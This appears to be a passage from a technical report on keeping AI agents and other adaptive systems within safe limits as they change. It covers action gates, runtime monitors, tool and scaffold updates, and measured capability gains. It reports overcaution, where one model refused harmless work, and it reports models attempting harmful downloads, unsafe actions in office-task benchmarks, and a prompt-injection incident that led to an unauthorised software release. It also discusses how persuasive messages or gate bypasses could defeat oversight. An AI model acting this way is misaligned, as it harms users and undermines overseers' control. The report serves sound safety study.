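There must also be a minimum time between failures. Wang and colleagues describe a second type of fallback that keeps adjusting its estimate of f. Each failure makes that estimate wrong, and the error takes time to fade. As the minimum time shrinks towards zero, the margin their formula requires grows without limit.

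The guarantee holds only if the sensors and actuators keep working. The monitor compares the measured state with the command's expected effect, so a wrong measurement produces a wrong estimate of f. The fallback needs the actuators to cancel the change, which a jammed motor can't do. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car whose brakes have weakened.

RSimplex also treats the safety rules as fixed. Wang and colleagues expect serious damage to change these rules too, but leave that problem open. A cracked wing, for instance, may no longer withstand a load that used to be safe.

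### Re-estimating a damaged aircraft's envelope

Ice on the wings or a jammed control surface changes which speeds and manoeuvres are safe, and the crew still has to land. In *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft*, Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues (2018) used reachability analysis to calculate how structural damage changes the envelope. This method works out which states a system can reach, or return from, with the control inputs it has.

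Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, designed a version that runs during the flight, and tested it on a simulated twin-engine airliner:

1. The system estimates the aircraft's lift, drag and pitching coefficients, along with the uncertainty in each. It uses data from accelerometers, gyroscopes, air-data sensors and satellite positioning.
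2. It finds the combinations of speed and climb angle at which the aircraft can fly steadily. Checking about 5,000 combinations took 21 milliseconds on a laptop.
3. It calculates which states the aircraft can reach from steady flight within five seconds and return from within another five, allowing for the worst error in the estimated coefficients. These states form the new envelope.
4. It marks the new limits on the pilots' displays.

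The effect of ice on the lowest safe speed is easy to calculate. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so the lowest speed is √(2W/(ρSC)), where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the largest lift coefficient the wing can produce. For the simulated airliner, which weighs 120 tonnes, this gives:

| Condition | Largest lift coefficient | Lowest speed in level flight |
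|---|---|---|
| No ice | 2.60 | 53 m/s |
| Ice cuts lift by 20% | 2.08 | 60 m/s |
| Ice also makes the wing stall at 8° instead of 14.5° | 1.53 | 70 m/s |

At 59 m/s, the healthy aircraft can bank 35 degrees in a turn. With the 20% loss of lift, it can barely fly level at that speed, and if it also stalls earlier, it can't stay up.

Other faults lower the top speed. When Lombaerts and colleagues simulated a horizontal stabiliser stuck 8 degrees from its normal position, the highest speed for level flight fell from 135 to 100 m/s. Above that speed, the elevator could not move far enough to balance the aircraft.

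A flight computer can use the new envelope to plan a route home. Di Donato, Balachandran and colleagues combined envelope estimation with flight planning and adaptive control in *Envelope-Aware Flight Management for Loss of Control Prevention Given Rudder Jam*.

These calculations show whether the crew can still control the aircraft, but not whether its structure will hold. Tang, Roemer and colleagues point out in *Methodologies for Adaptive Flight Envelope Estimation and Protection* that establishing the conventional envelope, which includes limits on structural load, usually requires wind-tunnel and structural tests. A crew can't run these tests in flight.

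### The danger of measuring the edge

Measurements from one flight condition describe the aircraft only near that condition. Tang and colleagues note that the crew can't know all of a damaged aircraft's limits until it has flown throughout its envelope, which may be inadvisable. For example, measuring directly where an iced wing stalls requires stalling the wing.

Flying steadily in the middle of the envelope is safer but provides little data. If nobody moves the elevator, the sensors can't show how well it works. In one simulation, Tang and colleagues deliberately raised and lowered the aircraft's angle to the airflow to get the data they needed. In another, their system detected within 0.4 seconds that the left elevator had lost 60% of its effect, but only because the controls were moving at the time. Lombaerts and colleagues' method reports greater uncertainty when the inputs are too small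 to reveal much.

Tang and colleagues solve this by extending the envelope in steps. Suppose a fault occurs at 400 knots and 20,000 feet. The system first calculates an envelope only for speeds of 350 to 450 knots and altitudes of 15,000 to 20,500 feet. As the aircraft descends, the system uses new measurements to calculate the next part.

The system extrapolates to make predictions further ahead. It can measure the change in a coefficient during cruise, then scale it by the ratio of air pressures to predict the change at landing speed. In a simulation with an elevator 25% less effective than normal, the prediction closely matched the simulated aircraft's response. But extrapolation is least reliable for conditions far from those already flown, and these can include landing, which the crew can't avoid.

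For control-surface faults, engineers can take measurements on the ground that would be dangerous in flight. Tang and colleagues propose a library of envelopes calculated in advance for known faults. The system identifies the fault and its severity, then interpolates between the nearest envelopes. This is fast and can be accurate, but it is hard to extend to airframe damage, which can take many more forms.

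### Adaptive barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula, h(x), that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The gate limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens to zero as the state approaches the edge. For the braking car, h is d − v²/(2a), the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that the guarantee depends on a correct model and on the system having enough control to obey the limit.

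An adaptive barrier function replaces an uncertain number in the model with a range that shrinks as data come in. Suppose engineers know only that the car's brakes slow it at 4 to 8 m/s². The gate must use 4, so at 20 m/s it requires 50 metres to stop. If gentle brake tests far from the wall narrow the range to 6 to 8 m/s², the gate can use 6 and require 33 metres.

The smaller distance is safe only while the range still contains the true value. If rain later reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres and the gate is wrong. If braking can change, the gate has to widen the range again as its measurements get older.

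### Testing whether a certificate still holds

All these methods start from a model of the dynamics. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a safety certificate directly against what the system does.

Their certificate is a function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. On average, B must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of B. For example, if B starts at 0.05, its average over many runs cannot exceed 0.05. Every run that becomes unsafe ends with B at 1 or more, so at most 5% of runs can become unsafe.

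Engineers often train B on data, and a change in the dynamics can break the third condition. The monitor tests this condition by making imaginary bets. It starts each run with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise. If B changes by Δ, the monitor multiplies its stake by 1 + λΔ, where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the stake by 10%, and an equal fall reduces it by 10%. The monitor bets more when B has been rising steadily and doesn't bet when B has recently been falling. A cap on λ keeps the stake from going below zero.

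If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the winning runs alone would bring the average stake above 1. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however long monitoring continues. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5% would require a limit of 0.05% for each run. That raises the alarm level from 20 to 2,000 and slows detection.

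The delay before a true alarm has no corresponding limit. In one test system, the certificate was wrong from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level. RSimplex can react much faster because it has a model to subtract, while the betting monitor has to separate a trend from random variation in B.

An alarm also doesn't mean an accident will follow. In another test system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region.

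They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm, controlled by an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They ran the arm 180 times with faults that rotated its commands or pushed its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. The monitor's alarm level could stay constant, start low to catch problems early, or start high to avoid early false alarms.

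| Alarm level | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | – | 46.1% |
| Starts high | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts low | 27% | 10.6% |

The 30 runs without a fault produced no alarms at any of these settings. In some of the remaining failures, the fault drove the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

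Stopping the arm didn't help it complete its task, and it finished only about 6% of the faulty runs. Cao and colleagues then used data from a few extra runs to re-estimate how the hand responded to commands, and corrected the commands to match. This raised the completion rate to 56% and cut unsafe runs to 0.6%.

### How fast an envelope can follow

An envelope can follow a changing system if the change stays within a known limit, happens slowly enough to detect, and shows up in the data before it causes harm. The speed of the change and the delay in detecting it determine how much extra margin the gate needs.

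Suppose the car's brakes lose at most 0.1 m/s² of stopping power per minute, and a monitor measures them at least every five minutes. The brakes are then never more than 0.5 m/s² weaker than at the last measurement. If that measurement was 8 m/s², the gate has to allow 26.7 metres for stopping from 20 m/s instead of 25. But if the brakes could suddenly lose half their power, the gate would have to allow 50 metres at all times, because a car 30 metres from the wall could hit it before the monitor detected the loss.

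Even a slow loss is dangerous if it goes undetected. Weak brakes don't affect a car that is cruising, so without regular brake tests, the driver might first discover the problem during an emergency stop. The tests have to take place far enough from the wall that the car can still stop even if the brakes turn out to be weak.

Zhou and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their survey of self-improving robots. Restrictions must take effect before recovery becomes impossible, and no guarantee covers sudden changes beyond the assumed limits. Going back to earlier software can undo a bad update, but it can't repair a mechanical fault or restore the old friction. When the surroundings change, the robot may have to explore a smaller region, and if no safe trial is left, it has to stop exploring.

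## Which limits survive a new scaffold, tool or fine-tuning

A gate's guarantee depends on the dynamics, the actions the gate allows and the fallback, but not on the controller. Engineers can therefore classify a change to an AI agent by which of these it alters.

Take the bank's invoice agent. Suppose the January gate admits only two actions, filing an invoice in a folder and emailing it to the accounts office. The safety rule is that the bank never pays an invoice that no clerk has checked, and it holds because clerks make every payment by hand. By July the bank has made three changes:

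- It has installed a newer model and rewritten the instructions. This affects how the agent chooses between its two actions.
- It has connected a payments tool, which gives the agent a new kind of action.
- The accounts office has installed software that automatically pays any invoice it receives by email. The agent's actions are the same as before, but one of them now moves money.

### Better choices among the same actions

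Fine-tuning, a new scaffold and more computation all change the controller. They may make the agent better at sorting invoices or more persistent after a refusal, but they don't give it a third action. If the gate never admits an unsafe action, the January limit also holds for the July model, by Wan and colleagues' theorem on replacing the controller.

The code that checks permissions is often part of the scaffold, so a team that replaces the scaffold may also remove the check or open a route to the tools that bypasses it. The check has to sit outside anything the team plans to replace.

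More computation can also make an agent act faster. Suppose a gate adds up a purchasing agent's orders once an hour and stops the agent when the total passes $10,000. If the agent can place at most 20 orders of $50 in an hour, it can never spend more than $11,000. If the company then runs 30 copies of the agent, they can spend $30,000 between checks, and the total could reach almost $40,000. A gate that checks every order, or limits the number of orders per hour, avoids this problem.

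Gates that rely on a trained detector need recalibration after any update. Zhou and colleagues note that a new policy can change both the situations a robot gets into and the features its detectors use, so engineers need to recalibrate with data from the updated system. They warn against simply raising the alarm threshold to reduce interventions. They also recommend logging proposed actions separately from executed ones, because frequent corrections by the gate can hide that the controller has become unsafe.

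### A new kind of action

The January certificate doesn't cover the payments tool. If the gate blocks anything that hasn't been certified, the old limit still holds, but the bank can't use the tool until someone has assessed it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) suggests what an assessor would have to write down. It treats each tool as a contract that lists what must be true before the tool runs, what the tool produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs.

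An update can also add new actions to a tool without changing its name. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to AI models. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool for running commands. One release added an input that lets the agent choose which command interpreter to use. Every old request still worked, so the change was backward compatible. But a safety rule written for one interpreter's commands may not block the same action in another's.

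Ameur and colleagues examined eight client programs and scanners. Six don't ask for approval again when a tool starts accepting more inputs, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the other two do. They then measured how often different rules would require new approval, using 604 releases of 39 public servers. In these releases, 1,197 existing tools changed the inputs they accept.

| Rule for asking the user again | Requests for approval |
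|---|---|
| Any change to a tool's inputs or description | 2,004 |
| Any change to a tool's inputs | 1,197 |
| Only if the tool may accept new values | 645 |
| Only if some old requests stop working | 617 |

The last two rules flag changes about equally often, but they flag different changes. The compatibility rule flags the 617 changes that break old requests. It does not flag the other 580, of which 412 widened what the tool accepts. At least 76 of the 580 added or widened an input that can redirect an action, such as its target or the destination of its data.

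Every rule would also require approval for the 907 entirely new tools. Even the rule that otherwise covers only new values would send the user an average of nearly three requests per release. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them, which would defeat the purpose of refusing by default.

### An old action with a new effect

The accounts office's new software changes what happens after the agent sends an email. In January, if the agent forwarded a fake invoice for $4,900, a clerk found the mistake in a few minutes. In July, the same email costs the bank $4,900. The gate still admits it because the gate's model of what an email does is out of date, so the certificate is void even though nobody has changed the agent.

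The AI Incident Database's *cline cli* page describes a real case of this kind. Opening an issue on a software project's website normally only adds a report to a list, but Cline, which makes a coding agent, had connected an AI model to sort these reports. An attacker reportedly hid instructions for the model in this workflow and then obtained publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, someone used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which installed another program that users hadn't asked for.

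Tools can change without the operator's knowledge too. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, analysed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Some of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool's behaviour changes.

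One way to detect such changes is to record a tool's responses to a set of test inputs and repeat the test later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProbeID* with 59 tools from 16 published servers. Over eleven weeks, 7 tools changed their responses although their version numbers were fixed. The method can't detect effects that don't appear in the response. An email tool that replies "sent" would pass the test whether the email reaches a clerk or triggers a payment.

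Past records don't help either. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when logs of an existing agent can predict the risk of a modified one. Its results assume that everything outside the declared modification stays the same. Six months of harmless emails sent before the payment software was added are no evidence about the emails sent afterward.

The bank therefore needs to know about changes to both the agent and the systems around it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes keeping a record of an agent's authority across releases, including which external systems it can affect, since many dangerous changes are visible in the configuration before they cause an incident. The record helps only if the accounts office knows that its new software belongs there.

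The bank can restore its rule by requiring the payment software to get a clerk's approval each time. Alternatively, engineers could have assumed in January that an email might trigger anything its recipient can do, just as they could set the car's gate for the strongest possible engine. The limit would then have survived, but the agent would never have been allowed to email an invoice.

### A code interpreter

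A code interpreter is a single entry on a permission list, but it lets an agent run any program it can write. If the interpreter can reach the internet and the bank's files, every program that uses them is a possible action, and nobody can certify each program individually.

Engineers can instead certify what the programs are able to affect. Suppose the interpreter runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, no passwords and only a copy of the files it needs. If the isolation holds, a program can at worst ruin the copy and waste computing time. A more capable model will write better programs, but this changes only the controller, so the limit still applies.

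Opening one network connection from the sandbox gives every program that could run there a new action, so the engineers have to certify the sandbox again. They also have to recertify it if the bank changes how it uses the sandbox's output. For example, if the bank starts automatically loading a spreadsheet from the sandbox into its payment system, writing a spreadsheet there can now affect payments.

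### Two safe tools that are harmful together

An AI agent that can both read a bank's customer files and send data outside the bank can leak those files, while an agent with only one of these abilities can't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises this example. Spera lists an agent's capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities together produce others, then applies the rules until nothing new appears. Two sets of capabilities can each be safe by this test but unsafe when combined. The smallest example needs three capabilities, for instance reading files, sending data and leaking, and one rule that the first two together produce the third.

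Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often this happens with skills, packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The 651 skills that passed an individual check make 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scan for ten dangerous combinations flagged 22% of them. From a human audit of 200 flagged cases, they estimated that about 18% of the scanner's hits were real risks. With one further assumption, this comes to about 4% of all pairs.

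Adding a tool to an agent that has 20 creates about a million new combinations, but engineers don't have to test each one. In Spera's framework, extra capabilities never remove a danger, so if the full set of 21 is safe, every smaller set is safe too. Engineers can quickly calculate what the full set can reach. Knowing all the rules is harder, and the calculation will miss any danger that nobody has written down.

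If the full set is unsafe, the bank can still keep both tools by making the gate track what the agent has done. The gate would allow sending until the agent opens a customer file, and refuse it afterwards. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a related method, which combines the policies of all the tools in a chain and allows only what every one of them permits. Adding another tool may break limits set separately for each tool, but it won't break a limit on what the agent may do after reading a customer file, as long as the gate detects every way of reading the files and sending data.

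### Memory and self-written tools

Persistent memory lets an agent use what it learned in earlier sessions. This mainly changes the controller, and Wan and colleagues' theorem explicitly covers controllers that coordinate their actions over time. Even if an agent remembers which proposals the gate refused last week, it can't get an unsafe one past a sound gate.

But memory can break an assumption about the state. Suppose the gate prevents the agent from revealing one supplier's prices to another by checking which files it has opened in the current session. This works if the agent starts every session with no memory of earlier ones. With memory, the agent can read one supplier's prices on Monday and email them to a competing supplier on Tuesday, when the gate's record is empty. To keep the limit valid, the gate has to keep its record of opened files for as long as the agent retains what it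 read in them.

Some agents also write and save their own tools. The limit survives if such a tool runs in the same sandbox and its actions pass through the same gate, but a tool that has its own password or keeps running on a schedule outside the gate gives the agent a new kind of action. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that even agents based on leading models often created tools with security flaws and reused them, so an agent's own description of a tool shouldn't count towards certifying it.

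### A gate that admits every message

Suppose the bank's gate lets the agent send any text to the clerks. In tests, clerks almost never agree when the January model asks them to skip a check, so the bank concludes that messages are harmless and certifies them all. The July model is more persuasive, and one clerk in twenty agrees.

A sound gate should cover a change of controller, which this appears to be, but this gate was never sound. Some possible messages would always have persuaded a clerk, and the January model didn't find them. The certificate therefore depended on that model's weakness, a condition missing from the gate's rules.

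Engineers can look for hidden assumptions of this kind by imagining the worst possible controller behind the same gate. If a limit is safe only because the model wouldn't think of an action or would refuse to take it, the limit depends on the model. Wang and colleagues' tests of skills show how much refusals can vary. When asked directly to carry out a harmful download, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it in all 39 trials and went on to run the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped at the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. An operator who tested the skills only with Sonnet might approve them and then switch to Haiku to save money.

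The bank can fix its gate by limiting the agent to preset message templates, or by making it technically impossible for a clerk to skip the check. Even then, people's responses can change. If the clerks come to trust the agent because of its good work, a message they would have questioned in January may persuade them in July. The dynamics have then changed, because the same message has a different effect.

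### The frozen-weights argument

Where no sound gate exists, safety may depend on what the agent can do. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that it is unsafe to assume a coding agent's abilities stay the same as long as nobody retrains the model. They describe an agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the model's frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which can change.

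Their mathematical result concerns an agent that revises its work in rounds. Let V be the quality of the current draft, starting at V₀, and let η₁, η₂ and so on be the average gains in each round. If quality can never exceed a fixed ceiling B, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

The gains can't add up to more than the room left for improvement, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, if quality starts at 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, at most ten rounds can each bring a gain of at least 0.05.

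Two assumptions connect this result to real agents:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent is able to make to its work, even though W stays the same.
- W sets a final ceiling on quality, which no scaffold that the model can build will exceed.

The first assumption is about cases such as an agent that can't tell whether its corrections work because one of the tests passes or fails at random. The agent writes and keeps a small script that isolates the test. In later rounds it can check corrections that it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same.

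If both assumptions hold, an agent with frozen weights must eventually level off, but it may improve a lot first. The formula limits only the total gain, so quality could stay at 0.4 for months and then jump to 0.8 after a scaffold change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as the weights, whereas AI developers now mostly schedule new assessments around training.

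A proof checker has confirmed the algebra, which is simple. The two assumptions are empirical claims, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that nobody has measured either. The ceiling is of little use for setting a limit because nobody knows how to calculate it for a given model. It covers only scaffolds that the model can build, so human engineers might build one that exceeds it. It also doesn't apply if the scaffold can retrain the model.

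The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their solutions to 55 programming problems, the average gain shrank from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the agents stopped working on each problem once they had solved it, which would make the average fall even without a ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell over time, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. The GPT-3.5 demonstration, in which a loop nearly doubled the model's accuracy, doesn't settle the matter either, because the loop may only have helped the model find solutions it could already have reached with enough attempts.

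Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these explanations, but they haven't run it. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. no tools
2. the ability to run tests
3. the ability to search code as well
4. the ability to write tools and keep them

For each scaffold, they would count the problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If a richer scaffold only helps the agent find the same solutions sooner, this count should level off at the same number as attempts increase. If it levels off higher, the scaffold has extended what the model can do. If it levels off no higher with any of the scaffolds, the first assumption fails for them, and checking only the weights would have missed nothing.

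Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they can't draw a sharp line between reasoning and making a tool. Writing a test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it gives the agent something like a new tool. A gate works without this distinction because it checks what an action can affect. The isolation script makes the agent more capable, but a closed sandbox still restricts it like any other program. An approval based on measurements of what the January agent could do, however, may no longer hold once the agent has the script.

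### Changes and their effects

| Change | Part of the safety argument affected | Does the limit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a newer model or new instructions | Controller | Yes, if the gate is sound and any trained detector still works |
| New scaffold | Controller, and possibly the gate | Yes, if the gate is separate and the agent can't bypass it |
| More computation or more copies | Controller and speed of action | Yes, if the gate checks every action or limits the rate |
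| New tool | Available actions | Yes, while the gate refuses the tool; using it requires a new certificate |
| New inputs for an existing tool | Available actions, under an old name | Only if the gate refuses the new inputs |
| Old action with a new effect | Dynamics | No, unless the original model allowed for the effect |
| Tool that is harmful in combination with another | Available actions and state | Only if the gate tracks what the agent has already done |
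| New program in a closed sandbox | Controller | Yes |
| Network access for the sandbox | Actions of every program in it | No, until someone certifies the sandbox again |
| Persistent memory | Controller and state | Yes, if the gate's records last as long as the memory |
| Tool written by the agent | Controller, or available actions if it runs outside the gate | Yes, if it stays in the sandbox and behind the gate |
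| More persuasive model, with all messages admitted | Hidden assumption about the controller | No |

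## How much capability changes after deployment

A sound gate protects the bank however capable its agent becomes. Without one, the January approval depends on an estimate of how much more the agent will be able to do by July. Researchers have measured such changes by changing a fixed model's scaffold, instructions or computing budget, and by retesting a model after fine-tuning it.

### Early estimates

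Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, such as adding tools or a scaffold. The original papers used different tests, and ten points on a maths test can't be compared with ten points on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

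1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the amount of training computation, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths, factual knowledge and dates, although OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 20 times as much computation. Without the tools, Toolformer would have needed more than 20 times its training computation to do as well, which is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training computation.

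Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some methods made the model much more expensive to run. For example, having a second model score 100 candidate answers to a maths problem multiplied the running cost by about 200.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Expressing the gains as equivalent increases in training also makes them look broader than they are, since a calculator helps with arithmetic, while 20 times more training would help with almost everything.

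In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service and answering science questions. In a simple scaffold, the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then improved the scaffold with better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance.

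METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily add much capability to a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. But METR had limited access to GPT-4 and expected that a lot of room for improvement remained. It had also spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, so its estimate of the gain from the developer's training may be too high.

### The same model in different scaffolds

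More recent experiments have found larger effects from scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

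For each model, the table gives the difference in percentage points between its best and worst scaffold.

| Model | 53 easier questions | 86 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap between the two scores falls from 28 points to 14.

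Some of the gap may come from tools. ReAct had a full web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gets nearly the same benefit from each of the other two scaffolds, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the structure. For Haiku, though, the structure clearly mattered. On the easier questions, it scored only 23% when it had to write a full plan first, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater, even though both scaffolds had the same tools. Changing scaffolds can therefore reduce a system's capability as well as increase it.

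In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve the scaffold of a coding agent that started with only a command line. In each round the coding agent attempted 89 tasks, a second agent analysed its failures, and a third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The system then checked the predictions and reversed edits that hadn't worked. All three agents used GPT-5.4, whose weights never changed. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%.

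To find out which edits mattered, Lin and colleagues added each part of the final scaffold to the original one separately.

| Part added to the original scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware (code that intervenes between steps, for example to force a final check) | 71.9% |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

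*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding scaffolds, cites this experiment to support its emphasis on tools, middleware and memory. For an assessor, the experiment means that an update can change a system's capabilities a great deal even if the instructions stay the same.

The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone did better than the complete four-part scaffold, 63% against 53%. Several parts made the agent recheck its work, and together these checks used up steps it needed for the task. Testing each component separately therefore doesn't show what the assembled agent can do.

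The improvement was also fairly specific to the 89 tasks in the test. The 7.3-point gain amounts to six or seven tasks, and Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to choose the best version and to measure its gain. The new scaffold solved 75.6% of 500 other programming problems, compared with 75.2% for the original.

The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that started to succeed after an edit, but only 11% of those that started to fail. An operator who used such forecasts to decide which updates to test would miss most of the new failures.

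Scaffolds also change quickly outside the laboratory. Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight scaffolds with the versions in the April edition of their study, about 90 days earlier. Three of their general observations from April already needed substantial revision.

### From almost no capability to most of the tasks

The largest jump from a scaffold change appeared in a test of office work. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, so that an agent could make mistakes without harming anyone. They wrote 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks that tempted the agent to do something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider.

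All six models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, first in its basic form and then with two additions. These were a set of skill files explaining the commands for each service and a page of ten rules, five about safety and five about working methods.

| Model | Tasks completed, basic | Tasks completed, with additions | Unsafe actions, basic | Unsafe actions, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
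| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |

The basic agents failed because they didn't know how to operate the services. They made up commands, and between 39% and 65% of their runs ended within three steps. The same models became both useful and dangerous once they had a manual. A tester who saw only the basic versions could have reported almost no unsafe actions, but only because those agents couldn't operate the services.

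Li and colleagues separated the effects of the two additions for some models. The skill files raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the rules offset part of the increase. Flash-Lite, running in Google's own Gemini CLI scaffold, acted unsafely in 48% of safety runs with the skill files alone and in 33% with both the skill files and the rules.

The rules sometimes did harm. One required agents to reject instructions hidden inside documents. In one task, a legal review included a warning not to amend certain contracts until the clients had been notified. Sonnet, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, noticed the warning, treated it as a hidden instruction, and changed all five contracts.

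These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary office work, since Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations. They also refined the additions on the same set of tasks, so the improvement in completed tasks may be smaller elsewhere. GPT-5.4 had a low rate of unsafe actions partly because it was too cautious, refusing to work in 39 runs after seeing a harmless technical warning.

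### More computation

An operator can also give an agent more time to work, which developers measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic use many more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could also submit new answers repeatedly.

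| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
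| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Computation may still matter on the two programming tests, where the gains were small but the usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times larger brought almost no improvement. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

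In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score on a test of dangerous skills therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test reveals and the capability better methods could reveal.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised a model's score by 9 points without feedback on whether its answers were right, and by 25 points with it. A deployed agent may gain the same advantage if its operator connects it to a tool that checks its results, such as a program's automatic tests. Without such a check, some of the gain may be unusable, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and an operator may not be able to tell which one is.

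The effect of a budget also varies between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks at three settings for how much they reason before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points between the low and high settings, while GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points. A customer can change such a setting quickly, without a new model, tool or permission.

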